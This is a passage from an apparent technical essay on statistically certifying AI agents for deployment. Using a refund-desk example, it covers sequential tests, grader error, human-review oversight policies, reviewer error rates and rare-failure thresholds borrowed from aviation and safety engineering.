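The number of test cases needed depends mostly on the gap between the agent's true success rate and the required rate. The refund shop requires 97% because it is unsure what a failure costs. An agent with a true success rate of 99% needs about 350 cases for an 80% chance of showing that it meets this requirement, and one with a true rate of 98% needs about 1,600. A supplier whose agent is only slightly better than the requirement should expect a long test.

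Whether such a test is worth its price depends on the stakes. Bhardwaj puts the cost of a complex run with a leading model at $5 to $15, so 630 runs would cost about $3,000 to $9,500, plus the time people spend checking them. The shop loses $6,000 a month for each percentage point its agent falls below break-even, so the test could pay for itself within a month or two.

### Stopping early

Each time a tester runs more cases after an inconclusive result and recalculates the bound, a bad agent gets another chance to pass by luck. *CELEUS* (2026), which presents a more efficient evaluation method, warns that ordinary intervals can fall short of their stated confidence level when a tester checks them repeatedly and decides when to stop based on the results.

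A sequential test sets rules for stopping that allow for these repeated looks. Bhardwaj adapts the best-known one, Wald's sequential probability ratio test, to agents. The tester chooses a good rate and a bad rate, here 97% and 95%, and after each case compares how well the two explain the results so far. A success is 0.97/0.95, or 1.02, times as likely from the good agent, and a failure is 0.05/0.03, or 1.67, times as likely from the bad one. Taking logarithms and rescaling turns this into a running score:

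- each success adds 1 point
- each failure subtracts 24.5 points
- the agent passes at +133 and fails at −75

These limits give the bad agent about a 5% chance of passing and the good agent about a 20% chance of failing, as in the test with 630 cases. An agent that makes no mistakes passes after 133 cases, and each failure adds about 25. Wald's approximate formulas give an average test length of 230 cases for an agent at 95%, 390 for one at 97% and 180 for one at 99%. A single test can still run past 630 cases, so the shop should plan for that.

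In Bhardwaj's experiments, which covered five models and three kinds of work, this method used 78% fewer runs than a fixed-length test. The reduction for the refund agent would be smaller unless its true rate was far from both chosen rates.

If the shop wants to be free to pause, continue or stop testing at any moment, it can use an e-value, which works like a bet. The shop starts with an imaginary $1 and multiplies its money by 0.97/0.95 after each success and by 0.03/0.05 after each failure. The agent passes if the money reaches $20. If the agent's true rate is 95% or lower, the money does not grow on average, so the chance that it ever reaches $20 is at most one in 20. An agent with a true rate of 97% needs about 610 cases on average to reach $20, more than under Wald's test. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) uses e-values for audits in which testers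 choose their next cases based on earlier results, as people do when they look for weaknesses.

*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) uses a Bayesian method that stops testing once the estimate of performance is precise enough. The conclusions don't depend on why testing stopped, but they do depend on what the tester assumed about the agent beforehand. They also don't by themselves limit how often bad agents pass. The method requires cases in random order and an agent that doesn't change during the test. The shop should meet both conditions when it uses Wald's test too. If the agent were given all the simple requests first, for example, it could pass before it reached a hard one.

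### Repeated runs and similar tasks

All these numbers are counts of independent cases. If the shop ran 63 requests ten times each, it would have 630 runs but still only 63 independent cases. In Bhardwaj's example, all 200 runs repeat a single scenario, so the pass applies only to that scenario.

Milletarì and Kundu separate the two sources of uncertainty. With M tasks and N runs of each:

- variance of the average score = (variance between tasks) / M + (average variance within a task) / (M × N)

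Running the same tasks more times reduces the error from variation between runs, but not the error from testing only a sample of tasks. In a simulation with 20 tasks and 20 runs of each, the correct standard error was 7.3 percentage points. Treating the 400 runs as 400 separate tasks gave 2.5 points, which made the result look almost three times as precise as it was. The simulation's figures imply that even unlimited runs of those 20 tasks would have reduced the error only to about 7.1 points.

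How much a repeated run is worth depends on the intraclass correlation, which *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) defines as the share of the total variance that comes from differences between tasks. If this share is ρ and each task has k runs, then:

- equivalent number of independent cases = total runs / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Two sets of published results suggest that ρ is about two thirds. GPT-6 Astra's results on ShellBench imply 0.63. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) ran a small coding agent eight times on each of 128 tasks. The agent failed every run on 83 tasks, passed every run on 10, and had mixed results on the other 35. The reported variances imply a ρ of 0.66. At ρ = 0.65, ten runs of each of 63 requests give as much information as about 92 independent cases, and one request can never give more than about 1.5 cases' worth, however many times the shop runs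 it. The refund agent's ρ could be different, so the shop should estimate it from a small pilot.

The right standard error also depends on what the tester wants to know. NIST's *New Report* distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. It notes that two models can differ significantly on the first but not on the second. The small coding agent did 512 runs per session, four on each task, and succeeded in about 19.5% of them. The standard error is 1.0 points for repeating the session on the same tasks and about 3.0 points for new tasks of the same kind. The usual formula, which treats all 512 runs as independent, gives 1.75 points and is wrong for both purposes. A deployment decision needs the figure for new tasks, because customers' requests will differ from those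 in the test.

Different tasks can also be too alike to count separately. If a third of the test requests concern the same faulty kettle, an agent that misreads the kettle's warranty will fail them all. The shop can avoid this by drawing requests at random from many days and products. If it cannot, it should group similar requests and calculate the standard error from the differences between groups. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluations, cites Miller's (2024) finding that accounting for such groups can more than triple the standard error. Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, a tester whose standard error triples needs nine times as many cases to reach the same precision.

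### Graders that make mistakes

A faulty grader shifts an agent's average score no matter how many cases it marks, so a longer test only makes the shop more confident in an inaccurate score.

Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, show how to adjust the pass mark. People check a small sample of runs that the automatic grader has also marked, which gives two estimates: D, the share of real failures the grader flags, and F, the share of correct runs it flags by mistake. If the shop permits a failure rate of r, an agent exactly at that limit will have this share of its runs flagged:

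- t = F + (D − F) × r

The refund shop's grader, which fails 5% of correct runs and passes 10% of incorrect ones, has F = 5% and D = 90%. With r = 5%, t is 9.25%. The agent has to do better than this by a margin that covers chance in the test and uncertainty about the grader:

- pass if flagged share < t − 1.645 × √(t(1 − t)/m + r²D(1 − D)/f + (1 − r)²F(1 − F)/s)

Here m is the number of runs that only the grader marks, and f and s are the numbers of failures and successes people found in their sample. If the grader marks 10,000 runs, and people check 500 and find about 15 failures, the pass mark is a flag rate of 7.5%.

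An agent with a true rate of 97% has about 7.5% of its runs flagged, so it passes only about half the time. If the shop ignored the grader and used the 500 human checks alone, the same agent would pass about two thirds of the time. The 10,000 automatic marks make the test worse because the shop is looking for a difference of 2 percentage points, and the 485 correct runs among the human checks are too few to estimate the grader's false alarm rate that precisely. If the shop knew the grader's error rates exactly, the agent would almost always pass.

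Feng and colleagues call this loss the "Oracle Gap" and work out when adding an automatic grader improves on human checks alone. They also found that prediction-powered inference, which combines human and automatic marks without modelling the grader's errors, could give a good agent a better chance of passing. But their own method shows what is wrong with the grader. For the shop, the problem is false alarms, so it should reduce those before paying for more automatic marking.

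### Retesting and the best of many

A developer whose agent fails may change an instruction and test it again. If each version's true success rate is 95% and each new test gives it a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of five versions passes is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. With 20 versions it is 64%. The shop can keep this chance to at most 5% by limiting the number of attempts in advance and dividing the 5% among them, so that each of five attempts has a 1% chance of wrongly passing. Each attempt also needs fresh requests, since a developer who has studied the failures can fix those cases without improving the agent elsewhere.

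When a buyer compares many agents and picks the one with the highest score, that score tends to overstate the agent's true success rate. Suppose ten agents all have a true rate of 95%, and each takes its own test of 500 requests. The standard error of each score is √(0.95 × 0.05 / 500), or about 1 point. The highest of ten such scores is on average 1.54 standard errors above the true rate, so the winner will typically score about 96.5% although it is no better than the others. The overstatement is smaller if all the agents take the same test, because their scores then rise and fall together to some extent.

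Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, measured this bias on 14 leaderboards. They repeatedly drew random samples of the tasks, re-ranked the agents on each one, and recorded how far the winner's score on the sample exceeded its score on the full benchmark. They then scaled this excess to the full number of tasks and subtracted it from the published score.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Best published score | Corrected score |
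|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 79.2% | 78.3% |
| τ²-bench, airline | 50 | 69.0% | 65.9% |
| τ²-bench, retail | 114 | 84.2% | 82.0% |
| τ²-bench, telecom | 114 | 98.3% | 98.1% |

The correction for SWE-bench Verified is larger than 7 of the 13 increases in its top score during 2025. Halving the bias takes about four times as many tasks.

To check the method, Xu and colleagues chose the winner on half of each benchmark's tasks and scored it again on the other half. Averaged over the 14 benchmarks, the winner's first score differed from its second by 2.4 points, and the correction reduced this to 0.7. The correction covers only luck in the choice of tasks, not errors from memorised answers or from developers who publish only their best runs.

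A buyer who copies the check doesn't need the correction. The shop could compare ten agents on one set of requests, then test the highest scorer once on a fresh set and apply the threshold only to the second result.

### Passing several tests at once

A deployment standard usually has several requirements, such as for refund decisions, explanations, handovers, identity checks and response time. If an agent has a 95% chance of passing each of five independent tests, it has a 77% chance (0.95⁵) of passing all five. If the shop sizes each test to give a good agent an 80% chance of passing, as in the test with 630 cases, the agent's chance of passing all five is 33%.

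To bring a good agent's chance of passing all five tests back to 80%, each test must give it a 95.6% chance of passing. For a 95% requirement and an agent at 97%, that takes about 1,060 cases instead of 630. The shop can often use the same requests for all five tests, so it doesn't need five separate sets of cases.

However, the shop does not have to make each test stricter. An agent that falls short on identity checks has at most a 5% chance of passing that test, so it has at most a 5% chance of passing all five. If an agent had to pass only one of several tests, each test would have to be stricter, because every extra test would give a bad agent another chance to pass.

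Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the tests are independent. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, advise against multiplying the reliabilities of a system's parts without evidence that the parts fail independently, and cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together. The assumption matters fairly little for the five tests, since the chance of passing all of them must lie between 75% and 95% however they are related. It matters much more when one agent checks another. Two agents that each miss 5% of errors will together miss 0.25% if their misses are independent, but up to 5% if they tend to miss the same errors.

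### Conformal certification

Mouzouni (2026), in *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration*, proposes a certificate that needs only 50 to 100 human checks. The method has four steps:

1. Put the same question to the system several times, for example ten.
2. Group answers that mean the same thing, and rank the groups by size.
3. Have a person mark the most common answer to each of n questions as right or wrong.
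4. Divide the number of right answers by n + 1.

The result is the "reliability level". On a benchmark of school mathematics, GPT-4.1 reached 94.6%.

A system can also use the underlying theory, conformal prediction, to return several answers instead of one. The user chooses a target, say 90%, and the human checks determine how many of the most common answers the system must list so that an acceptable one is among them at least 90% of the time. Weaker systems need longer lists. The guarantee holds however the system makes mistakes, but only if the checked questions and the future ones are exchangeable, meaning as interchangeable as random draws from the same pool. A model update, a new kind of customer or a hand-picked set of test questions would break that condition.

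The guarantee holds on average over all the samples of questions the tester might have drawn. Unlike a lower confidence bound, it does not limit the chance of being wrong about the particular agent being tested. It also assumes that the user fixed the target before seeing the data, whereas the tester calculates the reliability level from that data. If the most common answer is right for all 50 checked questions, the reliability level is 50/51, or 98.0%, while the lower bound at 95% confidence is 0.05^(1/50), or 94.2%. A system that is right 95% of the time has an 8% chance of a perfect result on 50 questions. The refund shop requires 97%, so it would accept this agent if it used the reliability level, but under the lower bound it should reject the agent or test it further.

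In Mouzouni's main results for GPT-4.1, coverage met the 90% target on two of five benchmarks and fell short on the other three, at 83.8%, 79.2% and 70.7%. Elsewhere the paper gives 98.0% for the benchmark listed here at 83.8%, without explaining the difference. Mouzouni attributes the shortfalls to questions that the model never answered correctly, so no list of its answers could include a right one. In theory the method should then return an unlimited list, indicating that it cannot reach the target.

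The certificate applies to the most common of several answers, so in deployment the refund shop would also have to run each request several times before paying any refund, and then act on the most common decision. That decision can be better or worse than a single answer. If a system is right 70% of the time on a question, a vote among ten answers will usually be right, but if it tends towards one particular wrong answer, more attempts only make that answer look more certain. Mouzouni tested single questions and answers, and leaves tasks with several steps and conversations with customers to future research.

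## Setting one threshold for the agent and its human reviewers

If staff check some of an agent's results before they take effect, what the customer gets depends on both the staff and the agent, so the shop can apply its threshold to the two together. An agent that handles only 80% of requests correctly may be good enough if reviewers correct most of its failures.

An oversight policy is the rule that decides which of the agent's results a person checks. A simple policy accepts a result if the agent's stated confidence reaches a cut-off and sends it to a reviewer if not. Let c be the share of requests accepted without review, a the success rate among those, and h the success rate of reviewed requests after the review. Of N requests, c × N skip review and c × a × N of these are right. Reviewers get the other (1 − c) × N, of which (1 − c) × h × N end up right. Adding the two and dividing by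 N gives the reliability of the whole system:

- R = c·a + (1 − c)·h

Suppose the refund shop compares two agents, X and Y, against a target of 95%, its break-even rate. The shop requires 97% while it is unsure of its losses, but 95% is simpler to work with.

| | Agent X | Agent Y |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate alone | 80% | 80% |
| Accepted without review (c) | 60% | 60% |
| Success rate among accepted requests (a) | 95% | 82% |
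| Agent's success rate on requests sent to review | 57.5% | 77% |
| System reliability if h = 98% | 96.2% | 88.4% |
| System reliability if h = 90% | 93.0% | 85.2% |

Each agent fails at 20 of every 100 requests. Agent X sends 17 of these failures to review, but agent Y sends only about nine. Even with perfect reviewers, agent Y's system would succeed on only 89.2% of requests. If agent Y stayed right on 82% of the requests it kept, reviewers with a 98% success rate would have to check at least 81% of all requests to reach the target. Agent X's system reaches the target at the current review rate, but only if the reviewers' success rate, h, is at least (0.95 − 0.57) / 0.4, or 95%.

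### Adding the cost of review

The break-even rate of 95% assumes that the agent works without reviewers. If each review costs k, the system has to earn that back through higher reliability:

- required reliability = 95% + (1 − c) × k / (b + l)

Here b + l, the difference to the shop between a correct result and a failure, is $60. If a review takes as long as handling the request from scratch, k is $1.80 and the requirement for agent X is 95% + 0.4 × 1.80/60, or 96.2%. Agent X and its reviewers achieve exactly that, so the shop would gain nothing by using them. If a review takes half as long, the requirement drops to 95.6% and the shop gains about $3,600 a month.

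### The READY study

*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, September 2026) turns this kind of calculation into a procedure for qualifying agents. The researchers work at Scale AI, which has a commercial interest in the result. *Introducing READY* (Xue, Chatrath and Zhu) presents the procedure to large companies as a suite of benchmarks, with more industries to follow, and argues that ordinary benchmark scores cannot show whether an agent is ready to deploy. The method and testbed are public, so others can check them.

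The study covered 16 agents and 750 clinical audits. In one audit, the agent must work out from a patient's record whether an intensive care patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It answers yes, no or one of two kinds of "indeterminate", and states its confidence. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run each agent on every case and save its answers and stated confidence.
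2. Split the cases at random into two halves of 375.
3. On one half, find the confidence cut-off that sends the fewest cases to review while keeping the system's estimated reliability at least 5 points above the target.
4. Freeze that cut-off and apply it to the other half. The system qualifies if the lower confidence bound on its reliability reaches the target.

The frozen cut-off and fresh cases matter because the cut-off that looks best on 375 cases does so partly by luck. Across 31 targets and all 16 agents, 95% of the chosen policies qualified with the 5-point margin, but only 46% did without it.

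One saved run per case is enough to test every cut-off, because review begins only after the agent has finished. If people approved individual steps during the run, their decisions would change what the agent did next, and testers would have to rerun the agent under each policy.

These are some of the results for a target of 76%:

| Agent | Accuracy alone | Discrimination | Cases reviewed | Estimated reliability | Lower bound |
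|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 0.681 | 29.6% | 85.6% | 82.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 0.601 | 39.2% | 82.8% | 79.7% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 66.4% | 0.676 | 33.9% | 80.9% | 77.7% |
| Qwen-3.7-Plus | 66.4% | 0.711 | 61.9% | 87.4% | 85.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 0.652 | 10.9% | 76.2% | 72.5% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 70.9% | 0.563 | 100% | 90.0% | 90.0% |

Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 are almost equally accurate, but GPT-5.4 needs a third more human reviews, an extra 960 per 10,000 audits. Its confidence has worse discrimination, meaning that it separates right answers from wrong ones less well. Across the 16 agents, the correlation between accuracy and discrimination was −0.12. With so few agents, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.4, but a buyer can't infer an agent's discrimination from its accuracy.

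Good discrimination does not guarantee little review either. Qwen-3.7-Plus has the best discrimination of all 16 agents but needs almost twice as much review as the equally accurate MiniMax-M3. An agent that states only a few levels of confidence offers only a few cut-offs, and the least strict one that met the target for Qwen-3.7-Plus exceeded it by a wide margin. Gemini-3.1-Pro stated only five levels and qualified only by sending every case to a clinician, which is equivalent to not using the agent. GLM-5.2 failed because its lower bound was below 76%.

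Chatrath and colleagues also tried a policy that sends every "indeterminate" answer to review, whatever the agent's confidence. On average, it needed slightly less review than the policy based on confidence alone (48.9% of cases instead of 53.0%), though they had expected it to waste clinicians' time. It needed less because indeterminate answers were wrong more often. The refund shop could likewise send staff every request in certain categories, such as items from discounted bundles, along with any other request on which the agent is unsure.

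The amount of review also depends on how success is defined. In 21.9% of runs, the agent made a serious procedural mistake, sometimes while still reaching a correct answer. When Chatrath and colleagues counted these runs as failures, the average review rate rose from 53.0% to 69.8%. The gap between Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 narrowed, with rates of 41.6% and 46.9% respectively. The paper's text describes both agents as undeployable under this definition, but its results show that both qualify.

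### The assumed reviewers

No clinician reviewed any of these cases, so Chatrath and colleagues assumed that 90% of reviewed cases would end up right. R cannot be higher than both a and h because it is a weighted average of the two. No agent reached 90% accuracy on the cases it kept at any cut-off, so R could not exceed 90% for any system.

Xue and colleagues list this limit among their findings, but it follows from the assumption. They also report that every system needs full human review at a target of about 85%. The 5-point margin largely explains this, because it raises the required estimated reliability from 85% to 90%.

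The comparison between the two similar agents also depends on the assumption. At the 76% target, they need this much review:

| Assumed success rate of reviewed cases | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 68.8% | 41.6% |
| 85% | 49.9% | 29.6% |
| 90% | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| 95% | 29.3% | 25.6% |
| 100% | 27.2% | 25.6% |

The two agents are nearly equal with perfect reviewers but 27 points apart with poor ones. So a hospital can't tell how much it would save by choosing Claude Sonnet 5 unless it knows how accurate its reviewers are.

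*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) varies the same assumption in a simulation of AI checks on payments in the main American food assistance programme. With AI and ordinary review combined, 24 jurisdictions reached the target if reviewers corrected 60% of the real errors that the AI flagged, and 27 did if reviewers corrected all of them.

### How often people catch an agent's errors

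Reviewers usually see the agent's result and decide whether to change it. Let g be the share of reviewed results that the agent already got right, and d the share of wrong ones that reviewers correct. If they never spoil a right result, then:

- h = g + (1 − g) × d

For agent X, g is 57.5%. Staff have to correct 95% of the wrong results they see to reach an h of 98%, and 88% even to reach the minimum h of 95%.

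People have done much worse than this in experiments. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks did not reveal. Participants fixed 28 of 71 such defects (39%), although the researchers had warned them that the checks covered only basic functions. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the final code at 4 or 5 out of 5. If refund staff corrected 39% of errors, agent X and its reviewers would reach only about 87%.

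Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects, while beginners fixed 17%. Experience with AI agents made no difference. Participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. A company that sets its reviewers an hourly quota may therefore lower h without noticing.

Experts also miss many errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), which tests an AI judge of teaching videos, experts caught 44% of planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of correct outputs. They often left their ratings unchanged even after noticing a problem, so the shop should count corrected results rather than objections.

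The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which may have taught the readers to trust the rest. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Despite this training, those whose chatbot advice contained planted errors scored significantly lower in diagnostic reasoning than those who got sound advice.

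In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answered questions with AI help, and those that already had the right answer switched to a wrong one only 1.7% of the time. But teams usually kept a wrong answer when an AI agreed with it, even if correct advice was also available. Forming an answer first may have helped teams resist bad advice, whereas a reviewer who starts from the agent's proposal has no answer of their own to compare it with.

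Reviewed cases are also harder than average, so the shop cannot assume that its staff's usual 98% applies to them. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5-mini with members of the public on questions about subjects including science, long texts and deception. People answered 49.9% of all the questions correctly, but only 28.4% of those on which the model was least confident. The model got 37.7% of these right, so handing all of them to people would have made the results worse. When people could see the model's two most likely answers, they did significantly better where the model was right but not where it was wrong. Specialists might have done much better than these participants.

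### When errors are rare

People miss more errors when there are few to find. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) review experiments in which people search images for a target, such as a weapon in a suitcase. Making targets rarer can raise the share that people miss from 10% to 30–40%. People can still see the targets about as well, but they become less willing to report one. Radiologists and airport screeners show the same pattern.

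The effect also occurs in tasks closer to checking refunds. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* cites an experiment in which people comparing pairs of faces missed 25% of the mismatches when half the pairs were mismatched, but nearly 50% when only a tenth were. A second reviewer may not help. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found that when most individuals miss a rare item, a majority vote can be less accurate than one person chosen at random.

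Reviewers may become worse at catching an agent's errors as the agent improves. In *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, participants checked a model that marked target letters in an image, and they accepted marks around the wrong letter more often when the model was more accurate. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that the cost of verifying very accurate output can therefore rise, and cites an analysis by Bastani and Cachon in which supervisors need higher pay to stay vigilant as AI becomes more accurate.

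A good oversight policy partly counters this by concentrating errors in the results that staff review. Of the results that agent X sends to review, 42.5% are wrong, so staff have a reason to look closely. If they instead reviewed every refund by an agent that is right 97% of the time, only 3% would be wrong.

Missed errors also inflate the agent's measured accuracy in the shop's supervised trials. If staff miss 40% of the errors, an agent that handles 95% of requests correctly will appear to reach the 97% the shop requires. The shop should therefore have someone else recheck a sample of the approved refunds in more depth.

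It is unclear how strong the effect would be at a refund desk. Several of the studies that Caruso and colleagues review found it only when participants learned after each decision whether they had been right, and staff who approve refunds rarely find out. Feedback that stressed misses made people more willing to report a target.

### The minimum reviewer accuracy

Chatrath and colleagues respond to the uncertainty about reviewers by reporting the lowest h at which each frozen policy would still qualify:

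- minimum h = assumed h − (lower bound − target) / share reviewed

For Claude Sonnet 5, the minimum reviewer accuracy is 0.90 − (0.826 − 0.76) / 0.296, or 67.7%. It is 80.5% for GPT-5.4 and 89.0% for GPT-5.6-Luna, whose reviewers can fall only one percentage point below the assumed 90%. GLM-5.2 has no minimum, because so few of its cases go to review that even perfect reviewers could not raise its lower bound to 76%.

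How demanding these minimums are depends on how many of the reviewed answers are already right. The published results imply that clinicians would review 111 of Claude Sonnet 5's 375 answers. About 50 of those would be wrong, and clinicians would have to correct about 14 of them, or 28%. For GPT-5.4, they would have to correct about 36 of 65 wrong answers, or 56%. If clinicians caught errors as often as the programmers (39%) or the teaching experts (44%) did, and didn't make any right answers wrong, Claude Sonnet 5 would qualify but GPT-5.4 would not. Clinicians may do better or worse than either group, so this is only a rough guide.

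A hospital still has to check that its clinicians meet the minimum. Chatrath and colleagues acknowledge that future studies should measure reviewers' accuracy and time directly. The measurement has to use the cases that the policy sends to review, at the normal pace of work and with the agent's answer on the screen if reviewers will normally see it. If testers plant errors, they should plant few, because reviewers are more alert when errors are common.

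The refund shop can avoid the assumption by testing the agent and its staff as one system. It freezes the cut-off, runs new requests through the agent and the reviewers, and has an independent expert judge every final result, whoever produced it. The shop then calculates the lower confidence bound as it would for an agent alone. If agent X's system really reaches 96.2%, the shop needs about 1,900 requests to have an 80% chance of showing that the system meets 95%.

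If the system falls short, a better display of the agent's work may not be enough. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new interface helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. The shop could instead have staff decide each reviewed request before they see the agent's proposal. This should keep the agent's mistakes from influencing them, but each review would then take as long as handling the request from scratch, and at that cost agent X only breaks even.

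## Thresholds for rare and severe failures

Human review works best against errors that are common enough for reviewers to expect them. It is much less effective against a failure that happens once in 10,000 requests. If the refund agent discloses another customer's data at that rate, it does so about 12 times a year, yet its success rate falls by only 0.01 percentage points. A test of 1,000 requests has a 90% chance of containing no disclosures.

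Average severity scores can also hide such failures. On the Princeton study's severity score, ten minor violations score 0.75, and replacing one with a violation of the highest severity lowers it only to 0.675. Pan and colleagues want benchmarks to report severity and the worst results instead of means.

A hard gate prevents this kind of offsetting because failing it is enough to block deployment. The shop should have few gates because each one also keeps out some good agents. It needs a gate for disclosures, whose cost has no upper limit, but not for wrong refunds, which the cost formula already counts.

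Nobody can prove that an agent or an employee will never disclose data, so a gate can't require it. If staff now disclose data three times a year, rejecting an agent that would do so once a year means two more disclosures each year. The shop therefore tolerates at most one disclosure a year, or one per 120,000 requests. It also blocks release after any disclosure in testing until it has found and removed the cause.

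The zero-failure formula requires about 360,000 test cases without a disclosure to show this rate with 95% confidence. That is three years' worth of requests, and it would cost $1.8 million to $5.4 million at Bhardwaj's figure of $5 to $15 for a complex run. An agent would need a true rate of about one disclosure in 13 years to have an 80% chance of passing. The result would no longer apply once the agent moved to a new model.

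### Targets from severity and exposure

Aviation and heavy industry have long dealt with failures too rare to count in a test. Regulators require that a failure that would probably destroy a large passenger aircraft occur no more than once in a billion flight hours, on average. The limit is once in 10 million hours for hazardous failures, which might kill a few people on board, and once in 100,000 hours for major ones.

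European guidance explains where the strictest figure comes from. Aircraft had suffered about one serious accident per million flight hours, and faults in their systems had caused about a tenth of these. The regulators then assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures:

- 1 in 1,000,000 × 1/10 ÷ 100 = 1 in 1,000,000,000

Even this famous number is therefore partly based on a guess, the round figure of 100. Under a second rule, which does not depend on that guess, no single failure may be catastrophic, however unlikely it is.

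IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, starts from a particular hazard. Suppose a chemical tank would overflow once in 10 years without protection, and the operator can tolerate one overflow in 5,000 years. The automatic shut-off may then fail at most once in every 500 times it is needed, which puts it at the second of the standard's four safety integrity levels:

| Level | Permitted failures of a rarely used safeguard | Permitted dangerous failures in continuous use |
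|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 uses | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 hours |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

The shop can reason the same way, starting from the harm it can tolerate, dividing that among the possible causes, and working out how much each safeguard has to contribute. If the agent alone would send out another customer's data 12 times a year and the shop tolerates one disclosure a year, a safeguard has to stop at least 11 of every 12 attempts. Thirty-five blocked attempts in a row would show this with 95% confidence. However, at one attempt in 10,000 requests, the shop would need about 350,000 requests to see 35 real attempts. It can plant attempts instead, but then it has to assume that they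 resemble the real ones.

These numbers cannot be applied directly to agents. One in a billion reflects the accident record of aircraft, and agents have no such record. Pan and colleagues point out that reports of AI incidents rarely include how many tasks the system performed, so nobody can calculate incident rates from them. Some customers will also try to trick the agent into revealing data, so its failure rate depends partly on their intent, unlike a valve's.

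Both industries also apply these probabilities mainly to hardware. Software fails because of mistakes in its design, so the standards instead require stricter development and checking as the possible harm increases. An inspector can trace each line of flight software to a written requirement, but can't do this for an AI model's behaviour, which developers train rather than write.

### What testing cannot show

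Butler and Finelli (1993) argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that no practical test can confirm that software meets the aviation target of at most one failure in a billion hours. Showing this with 95% confidence requires about three billion hours without a failure, which would take 34 years with 10,000 copies running day and night. Extrapolating from faults already found and fixed does not help, because near the target the gaps between failures become longer than any practical test.

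Engineers had hoped to get around this by running several independently written programs and comparing their results. If three programs each fail on one flight in 1,000 and fail independently, all three fail together on one flight in a billion. But if one in 1,000 of each program's failures comes from a mistake that all three share, they fail together about once in a million flights. Butler and Finelli objected that ruling out shared mistakes takes as much testing as the whole system would. The same objection applies to a shop that has a second agent check the first.

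Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked instead what a person may reasonably believe after a clean test. Someone who starts with no view about the failure rate, so that every rate seems equally plausible, should reason as follows after T requests without a failure:

- chance that the next n requests are also free of failures = T / (T + n)

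A clean test as long as a year's work therefore supports only an even chance of a clean year. With 360,000 clean cases, the chance rises to 75%. Much greater confidence requires evidence from outside the test, and Littlewood and Strigini doubted that any evidence then available was strong enough for the aviation target.

### Adding other evidence

Later researchers accept this limit and look for outside evidence to supplement testing. One candidate is the belief that a component has no faults, which is plausible for a small program that people can inspect completely or prove correct, but not for an agent, whose output varies from run to run.

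Suppose the shop puts a barrier between the agent and its customer records, and is 90% sure that the barrier is perfect. In *Software Fault-Freeness and Reliability Predictions*, Strigini and Povyakalo (2013) showed how to combine such a belief with a clean test while assuming the worst about an imperfect component. Let θ be the belief in perfection, and x the chance that an imperfect barrier would get through 120,000 requests without a disclosure. After a clean test of that length:

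- chance of a clean year = (θ + (1 − θ)x²) / (θ + (1 − θ)x)

With θ = 0.9, the worst possible x is about 0.49, which gives 97.4% confidence. Without the belief, the same test supported only 50%. Most of the confidence comes from the belief, since the shop could have claimed at least 90% before running any cases.

Littlewood and Rushby (2012) used the same idea for a system with two parts, in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems in which One Channel is "Possibly Perfect"*. A perfect barrier never fails, so a disclosure requires both an attempt by the agent and an imperfect barrier:

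- chance of a disclosure ≤ chance that the agent attempts one × probability that the barrier is imperfect

If the agent attempts a disclosure in at most one request in 10,000, and the shop is 99% sure of the barrier, the limit is one in a million requests, or 0.12 disclosures a year. The shop can support the one-in-10,000 figure with about 30,000 clean cases instead of 360,000. The agent and the barrier do not have to fail independently, because the calculation already assumes that an imperfect barrier fails at every attempt.

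The weak point is the 99% belief that the barrier has no fault. If it does have one, the shop could get 12 disclosures a year. The belief needs support from inspection, proof or direct tests of the barrier, because arithmetic can't show whether a fault exists.

### Limits the agent cannot waive

Such a barrier works because it limits what the agent can do, whatever it decides. Pan and colleagues recommend describing an agent's duties as carefully as a junior operator's but trusting it no more than unknown software. The agent's rules then become permissions and checks that it cannot override.

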